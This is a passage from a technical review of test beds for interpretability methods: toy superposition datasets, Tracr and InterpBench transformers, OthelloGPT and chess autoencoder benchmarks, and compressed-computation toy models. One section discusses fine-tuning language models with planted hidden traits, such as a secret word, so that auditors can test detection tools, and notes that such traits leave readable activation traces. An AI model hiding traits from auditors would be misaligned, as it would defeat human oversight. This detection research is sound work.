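The same argument applies with more features. If the network relies on the ReLU to remove interference, each feature has to supply its own signal. This requires ‖wᵢ‖² to be close to 1, so the total squared weight is about d, the number of features. If the features are so strongly correlated that their values vary in only m independent ways, the network can instead reconstruct every input by projecting it onto those m dimensions. The matrix WᵀW, which compresses an input and expands it again, is then this projection. Its diagonal entries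 sum to m, and this sum equals the total squared weight. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the second solution needs a tenth of the squared weight, so it is favoured by weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights.

Word counts don't fit into 1,000 dimensions exactly, so the trained networks used both mechanisms. For example, the network hardly reconstructed the word "Beatles" when given that word alone, but in running text it explained more than half of the word's variance, because related words such as the band members' surnames contributed to the reconstruction. The context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained the word. When the related words occurred without "Beatles", the negative offset and the ReLU suppressed the false reading.

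The two-word example behaves the same way if both weights are 1 and both offsets are −1. Each word then reads 1 when the two occur together and 0 when it occurs alone, so the network has effectively learned to detect the pair.

### Circles and clusters

Prieto and colleagues found that their network, like some language models, arranged the months in a circle. The circle results from how often the months occur near each other in text. January, for example, occurs near February and December more often than near August. Suppose the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The principal components are then waves around the calendar, and if the correlation falls smoothly with distance, the strongest ones after the overall average are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle per year. Month k then has coordinates cos(2πk/12) and sin(2πk/12), which put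 it on a circle.

A network that projects onto the strongest components preserves this circle. Seasonal words also align with it, so "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". If all twelve months occur in one passage, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, so the network does not falsely indicate that the word is present.

Whether the network learns a circle depends on how many dimensions it has. In a simplified version with 12 artificial features, the network learned a circle with fewer than 6 dimensions and opposite pairs with between 6 and 10, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. The number of dimensions also affected how related words were grouped. With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clear clusters of verbs, names, sports and so on. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. A dataset made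 from general web text also produced clusters, along with a circle for the days of the week, so the effect isn't specific to Wikipedia.

Independent features with random directions produce none of this, however many there are. But circles can also arise without correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, with each pair of inputs occurring only once, so there were no correlations. The network arranged the numbers in circles because it used their sines and cosines to compute the answer. Another network learned to give the compass direction between two US cities, and the cities' coordinates could be read from its vectors. When the researchers replaced everything except those coordinates with averages, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. Removing just the coordinates cut it to 22%.

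The authors call these features value-coding because a direction represents a quantity, such as latitude, instead of the presence of a property. A circle of months in a language model could therefore be a by-product of compression or part of a calculation. They suggest checking whether the arrangement reflects which features occur together, but they haven't tried this on a large model.

### Are random directions a fair substitute?

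Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue for using random directions. With realistic numbers of dimensions, each feature overlaps with its nearest neighbour almost as much in the best possible arrangement as in a random one. A network could hardly reduce this overlap by learning, so it might seem unimportant that the toy directions were never learned.

This argument concerns how much features overlap, but learned directions also differ from random ones in which features overlap. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features might share dimensions. Some hardly ever occur together, like marine biology and abstract algebra, so sharing saves space and rarely causes interference. Others share dimensions because they are related, like the days of the week. Random directions don't reproduce either pattern. Giglemiani and colleagues also concluded from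 their GPT-2 experiments that real activations aren't an unstructured bag of latents.

The difference affects what kind of mistakes to expect. If directions are random, false readings for "Christmas" come from unrelated features and look like noise, but if directions resemble those in the word dataset, false readings come mainly from texts about December. Someone inspecting such a latent would see plausible examples and could easily miss that the word itself was absent. Averaging over many samples removes random interference, but it would not remove interference from features that regularly fire together.

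It doesn't follow that the word dataset is the more realistic of the two in every respect:

| | SynthSAEBench-16k | Bag-of-Words Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies and joint firing | Set by formula | Counted in text |
| Strengths | Vary around 4 to 5 | Always 1 |
| Directions | Random, pushed slightly apart | Learned by a small network |
| Hierarchy | Explicit trees | Only as far as words imply it |
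| What one vector describes | Nothing in particular | A passage of 20 lines or paragraphs |
| Is every feature represented? | Yes, by construction | Not always |
| Can researchers change one property alone? | Yes | Mostly not |
| Does the network compute anything with its features? | There is no network | No, it only compresses and reconstructs them |

A language model's residual stream holds a vector for each token, and many of its features probably concern grammar, position or the next word. A list of the words in a long passage leaves out these features, as well as abstract ones, such as sarcasm, that don't correspond to any single word.

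Autoencoders are hard to score on the word dataset because researchers know which words occurred but not which ones the network represents separately. In SynthSAEBench, every true feature has a direction of length 1, so an autoencoder that misses one has made a mistake. In the word dataset, even words that the network reconstructed poorly had directions in sensible clusters, and an autoencoder that returned one direction for the whole group around "Beatles" might be describing the network correctly. Before scoring recovery, researchers would have to exclude words that the network doesn't represent individually, and the result would depend on the cutoff they chose.

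The choice of toy data can also change which method looks best. Matryoshka leads on SynthSAEBench at an L0 of 25 but does far worse than TopK on the independent, crowded data of Korznikov and colleagues. Shi and colleagues warn that these results aren't directly comparable because they come from different generators and matching rules. A ranking from one dataset is weak evidence for a ranking on another, let alone on a language model. Good reconstruction didn't guarantee good recovery on either dataset, which makes that finding more credible than any ranking.

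Prieto and colleagues leave testing autoencoders on their dataset to future work. Researchers could use it to test directly whether random directions are good enough. They could keep the words' firing patterns and train autoencoders on three sets of vectors: the learned directions, random directions of the same lengths, and the learned directions shuffled among words of similar frequency. Shuffling preserves all the overlaps between directions but breaks their connection with which words occur together. If the autoencoders recovered all three sets about equally well, random directions would be an acceptable shortcut, at least for features like these. If they did worse only on the unshuffled learned directions, SynthSAEBench would need a rule that links the directions to the correlations.

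## Testing methods on trained networks whose workings are known

Many interpretability methods are supposed to explain how a network computes something, so researchers need to test them on networks that compute with their features. SynthSAEBench and Bag-of-Words Superposition don't provide such networks. Researchers have made them by writing the weights by hand, training a network to follow a given plan, training it on a board game or a small mathematical task, and teaching a language model a secret. The more a network resembles an ordinary language model, the less its makers tend to know about how it works.

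### Transformers compiled from programs

Besides MLPs, a transformer has attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted average of what it reads from them to the residual stream. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. The compiler turns operations on individual tokens into MLPs, and operations that gather information from other tokens into attention heads.

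One of the programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, an MLP writes 1 for each "x" and 0 for any other token. An attention head then averages these numbers by giving equal weight to all tokens up to the current one. Tracr reserves separate, perpendicular dimensions of the residual stream for each variable in the program. Of this model's 14 dimensions, 12 hold the input, one holds the 0s and 1s, and one holds the answer.

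The workings of compiled models are known exactly, but these models are very different from trained networks. They have no superposition, and Tracr leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step found in nearly all language models. Nobody is likely to write a program for a whole language model either. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They report that Conmy and colleagues successfully used Tracr to evaluate a method that automatically finds circuits, which are the sets of heads and MLPs that carry out a task, together with the connections between them.

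Weights compiled by Tracr are so regular that another network can learn to translate them back into programs. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to do this. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it wrote computed the same function as the original. An interpretability method could therefore do well on Tracr models by exploiting patterns specific to the compiler. Because many of the model's programs were equivalent to the original but not identical, a scorer who accepts only the original program would reject many valid answers.

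Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze the other weights and trained one matrix to compress what the layers write to the stream and expand what they read from it. The model for counting "x" needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions. With 8 dimensions, the matrix discarded irrelevant inputs, mostly kept the relevant variables in separate dimensions, and put the position markers in superposition, since only one is active at a time.

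A compressed model for sorting numbers was less faithful to its program. It still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the compiled model was only about 0.8, even though the training loss rewarded matching the compiled model at every layer. The compiled model marks a token's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, whereas the compressed one seemed to store the position as a number along a single dimension. The program no longer exactly described the network, so scoring a method against the program would have penalized it for correctly reporting the new encoding.

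### Networks trained to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* (2024) obtains realistic weights in another way. It contains 85 transformers trained by gradient descent to follow the circuits of Tracr models. To train a network, we run the Tracr program on two inputs and copy the value of one variable from the second run into the first, which gives a new output. We do the same in the network, copying the activation of the head or MLP assigned to that variable, and train the network to give the same new output. The training also discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the result.

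The collection also includes one model that does a small language task. It completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had earlier proposed for this task in GPT-2 small. The model has six layers with four heads each and a residual stream of 64 dimensions.

These networks are well suited to testing circuit-finding methods, because researchers can count how many true components a method finds and how many false ones it adds. They are less useful for testing sparse autoencoders, because the key specifies which component carries a variable but not the direction or encoding it uses. Training may also fail to make a network follow its circuit closely. The sorting example shows why researchers shouldn't assume that it succeeded, and they can check by repeating the swaps on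 new inputs.

### Board games and the features they supply

Researchers decide how a network in Tracr or InterpBench should work, but when they train one on a board game, they decide only what it should learn. Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, on 20 million random games of Othello. In Othello, players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The network receives only a list of moves and predicts the next one, and more than 99% of its predictions are legal. The rules determine the board after every move, so researchers can label each activation vector with the state of every square.

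The labels still depend on the researcher's choice of description. Linear probes trained to tell whether a square on an Othello board was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda and colleagues relabelled the same squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Accuracy then exceeded 99%, because these labels, unlike the first set, matched directions in the activations.

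Early in 2024, researchers tested whether a sparse autoencoder would find these directions without labels. They trained their own OthelloGPT and an autoencoder with 1,024 latents on its sixth layer. Of the 192 combinations of square and state, probes detected 180 with an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Only nine of the 180 had a latent that passed the same threshold, and all nine latents detected whether a square was empty. This is easy to compute, because a square outside the centre is empty until its name appears in the list of moves, whereas determining whose disc is on it requires keeping track of flips.

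The setup explains some of the failure. This OthelloGPT was trained on far fewer games than the original and predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, and the autoencoder used one shared matrix for encoding and decoding. With separate matrices and earlier layers included, the count rose to 33. One reader also suspected severe undertraining. But another group reported very similar results on the original OthelloGPT with dictionaries of several sizes, so the weaker network can't be the whole explanation.

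The board may be a bad fit for the method. Every square is in one of three states, so a dictionary with one latent for each state of each square needs 64 active latents on every input. As with the toy features that always came in combinations, an L1 penalty may favour latents for combinations. If neighbouring squares often hold discs of the same colour, one latent for the whole run incurs a smaller penalty than a separate latent for each square. The features also aren't very sparse. After 30 moves there are 34 discs on the board, so 27% of the 128 possible pairings of a square with a colour are present. In chess, at most 4% of the pairings of a square with a piece are present (32 of 768).

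### The 2024 benchmark

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, turned both games into a benchmark. They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game on the sixth layer of OthelloGPT and of a similar network trained on 16 million human chess games. They scored them in two ways:

- Coverage takes each property on a list, such as "there is a knight on f3", finds the latent with the best F1 as a detector for it, and averages these scores.
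- Board reconstruction first selects, for each property, the latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they fire. It then predicts that the property is present whenever any of them fires, and scores the predicted board against the true one with F1.

The best results for the positions of pieces were:

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
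|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage can be near 0.5 even when the board is almost fully recoverable. Suppose three latents each fire on a different third of the boards with a knight on f3, and never on any other board. They might stand for "knight on f3 with the king castled" and two other common arrangements. Each has perfect precision but a recall of only 1/3, which gives an F1 of 0.5, yet together they detect the knight every time. The scores are therefore compatible with an autoencoder that captured most of the board in units other than single squares, as the early results on Othello also suggested.

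Networks with random weights scored far lower than trained ones on the Othello benchmark, whereas on automated interpretability they came close. Othello's board can't be read off a single token, so latents that respond to one token don't help much. Autoencoders with 8,192 latents looked no better than those with 4,096 on the usual measures, L0 and how well they preserved the network's predictions, but they did better on the benchmark's measures, coverage and reconstruction.

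It isn't clear how much of the improvement since the early test is real. Karvonen and colleagues used a better network, larger dictionaries and several types of autoencoder, but they also changed the scoring, replacing a pass mark for each latent with an average score and leaving out empty squares. They acknowledge that their list of properties reflects what researchers know about the games. The chess list also includes strategic properties such as pins, which they chose partly from earlier work on AlphaZero.

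### Does the network use the features on the list?

As with the words in Bag-of-Words Superposition, an autoencoder that misses a listed feature has made a mistake only if the network represents that feature separately. A successful probe doesn't show that it does, or even that the network uses the information. For example, Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues that a suitable random MLP layer allows a linear readout of whether any given pair of its inputs is active, although nobody trained the layer to compute anything.

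There is better evidence for OthelloGPT, from experiments that edit its internal representation of the board. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) changed a disc's colour or removed the disc by adding a vector at every layer, then checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. It did so with almost no errors, even after several edits at once. The researchers searched over edit strengths separately for each test position, which makes success easier, but the result would be hard to explain if the network didn't use this representation.

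The same work casts doubt on the list of 192 features. Lee and colleagues trained a probe with one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. It turns the activation vector into a matrix B and scores the claim that square s is in state c as

rₛᵀ B f_c

With 52 numbers per square and 2 per state, the probe was about as accurate as 192 linear probes while using 42% fewer parameters. The linear probes' directions could also be computed from its parameters. Perhaps the network represents squares and colours separately and has a way of binding them, and the 192 directions are only combinations of these. If so, an autoencoder could recover the representations the network uses and still fail the benchmark, or pass it with latents that miss the shared structure.

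*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fitted a small decision tree to each MLP neuron to predict its activity from the board, the last move and the discs just flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical rule requires several conditions at once, for example that one square is empty, the next holds an opponent's disc and the one after it holds the player's own, which makes a move on the empty square legal.

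To test whether the network uses these rules, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern and looked at positions where only that pattern made a certain move legal. With the squares around the centre excluded, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of these positions, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons matter for the patterns that the trees assign to them, but in most positions the network still had some other way of predicting the move. They also released a tool that returns the neurons for a given rule, so others can check whether their methods find the same neurons, although these reference answers are themselves the output of another method and contain its errors.

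A list of board states also leaves out how the game changes over time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites work by Vafa and colleagues in which a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. A network can have a decodable board and near-perfect legal play while relying partly on memorised sequences. Cao and colleagues tested whether illegal moves could be detected from the activations. They measured how far the activation vector moves at each step, and compared the four steps starting at a given move with the four before it. This detected illegal moves with an AUROC of about 0.68. When they measured the steps in the latents of eight types of autoencoder instead, several types did better, and the best reached about 0.75. This test needs no list of features, but it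 can't distinguish a dictionary of true features from one that happens to make sudden changes more visible.

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when probes and autoencoders differ. Karvonen and colleagues take the probes' higher scores as a sign that autoencoders miss some of the information in the network. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) argues that autoencoders give a better account of compositional features in OthelloGPT, and that probes mainly detect whatever helps them classify. Both could be true, because only probes are trained with labels.

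One way around the problem is to compare how useful the features are, rather than whether they are the same. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* applies this to the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. Researchers computed a dictionary from labels of the concepts relevant to the task, then compared autoencoders with it on how well they separate those concepts and allow someone to control the output. Recent types of autoencoder were competitive with the labelled dictionary. However, an autoencoder can score well with different but equally useful features, so the score doesn't show whether its latents are the network's own features.

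### A toy model that seemed to compute in superposition

A network might also use superposition to compute more functions than it has neurons. Hänni and colleagues had shown by construction that this is possible for simple logical functions, but a construction doesn't show that training would ever find such weights. In 2025 Braun and colleagues presented a small trained network that appeared to do it. They wanted it as a test case for parameter decomposition, a family of methods that splits a network's weights instead of its activations. These methods write the weights as a sum,

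W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

and look for parts such that only a few are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input. Each part should then correspond to one mechanism. If a network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, neurons are the wrong units, and a good decomposition should still find 100 parts.

The network had 100 input features, each usually zero and otherwise a random value between −1 and 1. For each feature x, the target output was x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix embedded the features in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and a layer of 50 ReLU neurons took its input from the stream and added its output back. The stream carried x forward, so the neurons seemingly only had to compute the 100 ReLUs. If each neuron computed one feature's ReLU perfectly and the other 50 ReLUs were not computed at all, the squared error would be 0.083 per active feature. The trained network's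 error was about 0.06, and it treated all features alike. Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat and colleagues challenged this in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025). Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not quite perpendicular, so the stream returns x with a small amount of every other feature mixed in. The neurons have to correct this as well, and their real target is

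ReLU(x) + Mx

where the entries of M are the overlaps between directions, with their signs reversed. M looks like a nuisance, and one would expect the network to do worse because of it. But when Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage over the naive solution disappeared. As they increased the size of the entries from zero, the loss fell almost in proportion, reached its lowest point near 0.03 and rose again.

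Braun and colleagues suspected that the residual stream only helped with training. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with M, then continued training it without M. The loss immediately returned to the naive level or higher, so the network hadn't learned a solution that worked without the noise.

A rough calculation, which none of these works gives, suggests why noise helps. Suppose that one feature is active and that the neurons' input weights are never negative, as was nearly true of the trained network. If the feature's value is negative, no neuron fires. If it is positive, the network multiplies the input by a matrix K, the product of its two weight matrices, and K should equal I + M, where I is the identity. With 50 neurons, K can cover only 50 of the 100 dimensions. When M is zero, every direction counts equally, so the network loses half of its target whichever 50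 it covers. A symmetric random M makes the target larger along some directions and smaller along others. The network can then cover the 50 largest and lose less. If the entries of M have standard deviation σ, the loss per active feature is about

(0.25 − 4.2σ + 75σ²)/3

This equals 0.083 at σ = 0 and has a minimum of 0.063 at σ = 0.028. The embedding in 1,000 dimensions gives σ = 1/√1000, or 0.032, which by coincidence is close to the most helpful amount. The calculation is idealized, because non-negative input weights can't usually pick out exactly the best 50 directions. But it agrees with the measured losses and with Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the neurons' weights lie mostly in the 50 directions that M enlarges.

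Shi and colleagues point out that the published curves come from single training runs, and that a solution built by hand from M beats the naive one but does not match the trained network, so the full mechanism is still unknown. Still, the control with M set to zero is strong evidence against the original reading. A decomposition method that returned 100 parts from this network would have matched the intended answer, even though the network's advantage came from the noise.

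### Repairing the toy model

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) responded by changing the toy model. They removed the residual stream, which makes M zero, and replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error. Removing the stream alone wasn't enough, because with squared error the network again handled half the features and ignored the rest.

Training on the fourth power of the errors, rather than the square, strongly favours sharing the neurons. When a feature has strength 1, the naive solution's error is 0 for half the features and 1 for the others, so the average squared error and the average fourth power are both 0.5. Suppose the features instead share neurons, so that each gets half of its correct output, and the small errors on the other 99 outputs have squares that add up to 0.25. The squared error is still 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, but the fourth power of the main error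 is only about 0.06, and the small errors add almost nothing.

Features did share neurons in the new network. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The set of neurons a feature uses identifies it, like a code word. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity caused by one feature onto the neurons of another, the network's strongest output was the second feature in every pair they tested. They also replaced the weights with a simplified version that had the same code words but just three adjustable numbers. This raised the loss by only 13%, whereas the naive solution's loss was 28 times that of the trained network. Exponents from 2.5 to 8 all spread the errors evenly across features, so the exponent doesn't have to be 4.

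This answer key is much better supported than the one it replaces, because it rests on interventions and a near-complete description of the weights rather than a comparison of losses. It is still incomplete, since the trained network does slightly better than the simplified version and the researchers only partly understand why. The trained network also consistently returns too small an output, about 81% of the correct value. The researchers plan to use the network to test parameter decomposition, as Braun and colleagues had planned for the original.

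The compressed computation case resembles that of Tracr's compressed sorting model. In both, people designed a task with a particular solution in mind, and training found another that did as well or better. The sorting model's makers noticed this because they compared it with the compiled version layer by layer. With compressed computation, people relied on a good loss instead of such a check until someone removed a part of the setup that was thought to be irrelevant. Anyone who uses a trained toy model as ground truth should therefore first try to disprove the supposed mechanism, by removing each incidental part of the setup and by editing the weights or activations to see whether the output changes as predicted.

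### Language models with planted behaviours

None of these networks is a general language model. Researchers can create a known answer in one by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of examples, so that it acquires a particular trait. They may teach it a false fact, or a secret word that it must hint at but never say. An investigator who doesn't know the trait then tries to discover it with interpretability tools. The language model is realistic, but researchers know much less about its workings than in the other cases. They know the behaviour they trained but not the features or circuits that produce it, so a successful test shows that a tool can help find such behaviours, but not that its account of the mechanism is correct.

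The way researchers plant the trait can also make it too easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran models on unrelated text before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations on the first few tokens. Even this simple comparison indicated the subject of the fine-tuning, and adding the average difference to the model's activations made it produce text similar to the training examples. A behaviour that emerges gradually from broad training might leave no such trace, so success on these models may overstate how well a tool would do in practice.

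Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because every example in the fine-tuning set is about the same subject and a constant shift towards it lowers the loss on all of them. Mixing in ordinary text, which penalises such a shift, removed most of the trace. It could also weaken the planted trait, so researchers who do this need to confirm that the model still has it. They should also run the subtraction as a baseline. If it reveals the trait as readily as a sparse autoencoder does, the test provides little evidence about the autoencoder.

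## Improving a method on toy data and checking that the gain carries over

Toy data are useful for developing methods because experiments on them run quickly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can train an autoencoder on SynthSAEBench in 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin needed about 12 hours to train one on 1.5 billion tokens from Gemma-2-2B. Researchers can therefore try dozens of ideas on synthetic activations in the time it takes to try one on a language model, but they want the ideas that also work on the language model.

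### The working loop

A careful way to use toy data has five steps:

1. Train the old and the new version of the method on toy data, with several random seeds and each at its own best settings, and compare how well they recover the features.
2. Change one property of the toy data at a time until the gain disappears. This shows which assumption the gain needs.
3. Write down a prediction for a language model before training anything on it. The prediction should name a metric, a direction, a minimum size and a case in which nothing should change.
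4. Train both versions on real activations, again with several seeds, and evaluate them.
5. If the prediction fails, return to the list of assumptions, find a change to the toy data that removes the gain there too, and derive a new prediction from it.

The prediction has to come first because there are many metrics to choose from afterwards. Chanin analyzed 34 metrics on one set of autoencoders. If the metrics were independent and each had a 2.5% chance of showing a false improvement, a worthless change would have a 58% chance of appearing to improve at least one. Real metrics are partly correlated, so the true figure is lower, but still too high to justify reporting whichever metric went up.

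Cases where the method should make little difference are also useful tests. For example, a fix for absorption should make the latent for "starts with S" fire on the token "short", but it should do little for a concept that has no more specific concepts below it. If both improve equally, the fix probably works for some other reason.

Informed initialisation starts an autoencoder's directions from information in the data instead of at random. Pierre Peigné proposed it in 2023 and found a gain, but evaluated it only on toy data. A rough calculation shows why the gain might not carry over. In the simplest version, the starting directions are activation vectors. When five perpendicular features of equal strength are active, as in Conjecture's toy data, an activation vector has a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each of them. When 100 are active, the similarity is only 0.1, little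 better than the 0.09 or so between a given feature and the closest random direction in a dictionary of the size that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B. The advantage over random initialisation should therefore shrink as more features are active, which could be tested first on toy data and then on a language model.

### Does failure on toy data predict failure on a language model?

Researchers also use toy data to rule out methods. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test because it gives sparse autoencoders the linear features they were designed for. They argue that an autoencoder that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues make the same argument about their toy data, which has independent features.

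The argument is valid only if the toy data are at least as easy as real activations in every respect that matters to the method. SynthSAEBench is easier in some ways, since it has no noise, no curved features and an unlimited supply of independent vectors. In other ways it may be harder:

- **Overlap.** Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 10 trillion random directions in 6,000 dimensions would have an average closest overlap of about 0.1. Their own directions have about 0.15. By their estimate, then, the benchmark is more crowded than a large language model, although it roughly matches a billion features in a model the width of Gemma-2-2B.
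- **Arrangement.** Random directions lack the helpful arrangements that a trained network can learn.
- **Hierarchy.** Parents in SynthSAEBench almost never fire without a child, which makes absorption unusually tempting.

Toy data can also be harder when its features are independent, because a network can't use related features to help reconstruct one another. The network of Prieto and colleagues, for example, reconstructed "Beatles" with help from related words. It is less clear whether an autoencoder would benefit from such correlations, because they also encourage it to mix features. More realistic frequencies did help three of the four types of autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues tested.

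The argument that a toy failure carries over to real models is much stronger when researchers know why the method failed. An L1 autoencoder absorbs a parent feature because this activates fewer latents, and that incentive exists wherever one feature implies another. Researchers knew from this what to look for in Gemma-2-2B, and they found it. But nobody has fully explained why BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka failed on 3,200 equally frequent features. Until someone does, researchers won't know what to look for in a language model, and the failure might only occur when features are more crowded than in any real model.

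### Five patterns that SynthSAEBench reproduces

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, by listing five results from language models that also appear on it. They conclude that performance on the benchmark transfers to language models.

How much each match supports this depends on whether a poor imitation of a language model would have produced it too:

| Pattern | Would quite different toy data show it? |
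|---|---|
| Matryoshka has the best latents despite poor reconstruction | No, Matryoshka fails on the data of Korznikov and colleagues |
| Matching pursuit reconstructs best but has poor latents | Probably, if the directions are crowded |
| Probes trained on labels detect features better than latents do | Almost certainly |
| As L0 rises, latents miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms | Almost certainly |
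| BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well | Yes, both fail on the data of Korznikov and colleagues |

The third and fourth patterns would follow from almost any set of sparse features. A probe that learns from the right answers should beat a method that never sees them, and an autoencoder that activates more latents will catch more features but also make more errors. Only Matryoshka's lead clearly favours SynthSAEBench over other toy data. The language model evidence for that lead comes from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which released a suite of eight tests and more than 200 trained autoencoders. Two of those tests later turned out to be unreliable, so the match between toy data and language models is weaker to the extent that Matryoshka's lead depends on them.

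All five patterns were also known before the benchmark existed. Its makers had to choose most of the settings by judgement, and they could have stopped adjusting them once the results looked familiar. Nothing suggests that they did this deliberately, but a match with known results is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

The benchmark does suggest new predictions. Matching pursuit rebuilt vectors partly by exploiting chance overlaps, and this advantage shrank as the number of dimensions grew. If the same happens in language models, matching pursuit's lead in reconstruction should be smaller in wide models than in narrow ones of the same family, at the same L0 and ratio of latents to dimensions. The test would be imperfect because wide models also differ from narrow ones in other ways. But it would still be useful because the prediction could turn out to be wrong, whereas the five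 patterns are already known to hold.

### Why the rankings conflict

Matryoshka comes first on SynthSAEBench at an L0 of 25, but it is among the three types of autoencoder that recover almost nothing in the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues. To test whether the difference in data explains this, Korznikov and colleagues trained their four types of autoencoder on SynthSAEBench itself, and Matryoshka came last.

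| | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Korznikov and colleagues, own data | Korznikov and colleagues, SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 21 | 32 | 21 |
| Standard deviation of interference | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Frequencies | Power law | Equal or long-tailed | Power law |
| Hierarchy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Latents per true feature | 0.25 | 1 | Not stated |
| Active features in the data | 34 | 20 | 34 |
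| L0 of the autoencoder | 15 to 45 | 20 | 20 and 100 |
| Score | MCC and F1 | Share of features above cosine 0.8 | MMCS |
| Matryoshka's place | First of five at L0 = 25 | One of three failures | Last of four |

Crowding and frequencies are the same in the first and last columns, so they can't be the whole explanation. At an L0 of 20, Korznikov and colleagues report an MMCS of 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka.

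Part of the conflict comes from the scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's Matryoshka autoencoder had 4,096 latents and an MCC of 0.79, which averages over its 4,096 matched pairs. MMCS averages over all 16,384 features. If the 12,288 features without a latent had a closest match at the chance level of about 0.14, the same autoencoder would get an MMCS of only

0.25 × 0.79 + 0.75 × 0.14 = 0.30

Matryoshka came last in the other experiment with almost the same score. An MMCS of 0.3 can therefore be a good result for an autoencoder with a narrow dictionary but a poor one for an autoencoder with a wide dictionary.

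Korznikov and colleagues don't state the width, but their TopK result sets a minimum for it. If one latent is the closest match for g perpendicular features, its cosines with them add up to at most √g, so L latents can give N features an average cosine of at most √(L/N). For 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, that is 0.5. TopK reached 0.825 at an L0 of 100, which would take at least about 11,000 latents. The true directions aren't quite perpendicular, so the minimum could be somewhat lower. If all four types had the same width, Matryoshka had far more latents than in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment and made poor use of them.

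Matryoshka's loss to BatchTopK is much less puzzling. The gap was only 0.013 at an L0 of 20, where BatchTopK was also slightly ahead on MCC in the original benchmark, so the two results hardly disagree.

The results for JumpReLU are harder to reconcile. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it nearly identical to BatchTopK, while Korznikov and colleagues found it clearly better at an L0 of 20 and about equal at 100. Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU's starting values for synthetic data and gave Matryoshka a loss that revives dead latents separately in each block. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own toy data.

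Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison doesn't include TopK, so the type that did best in one set of experiments wasn't tested in the other. They varied correlation, frequency, feature strength and hierarchy, and Matryoshka mostly kept its lead. But those experiments all used 4,096 latents and the same training recipe, so they don't show whether the lead would hold if either changed. To settle this, someone could train all the types with 4,096 and 16,384 latents under both recipes, then compute both scores.

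### How noisy the tests on language models are

Even a perfect toy benchmark would leave the problem of confirming a gain on a language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which Chanin published in May 2026, examines six of the tests that researchers use for this. They include automated interpretability, sparse probing with k latents, and RAVEL, the editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used. The other three are:

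- sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5 and a more careful way of fitting the classifiers
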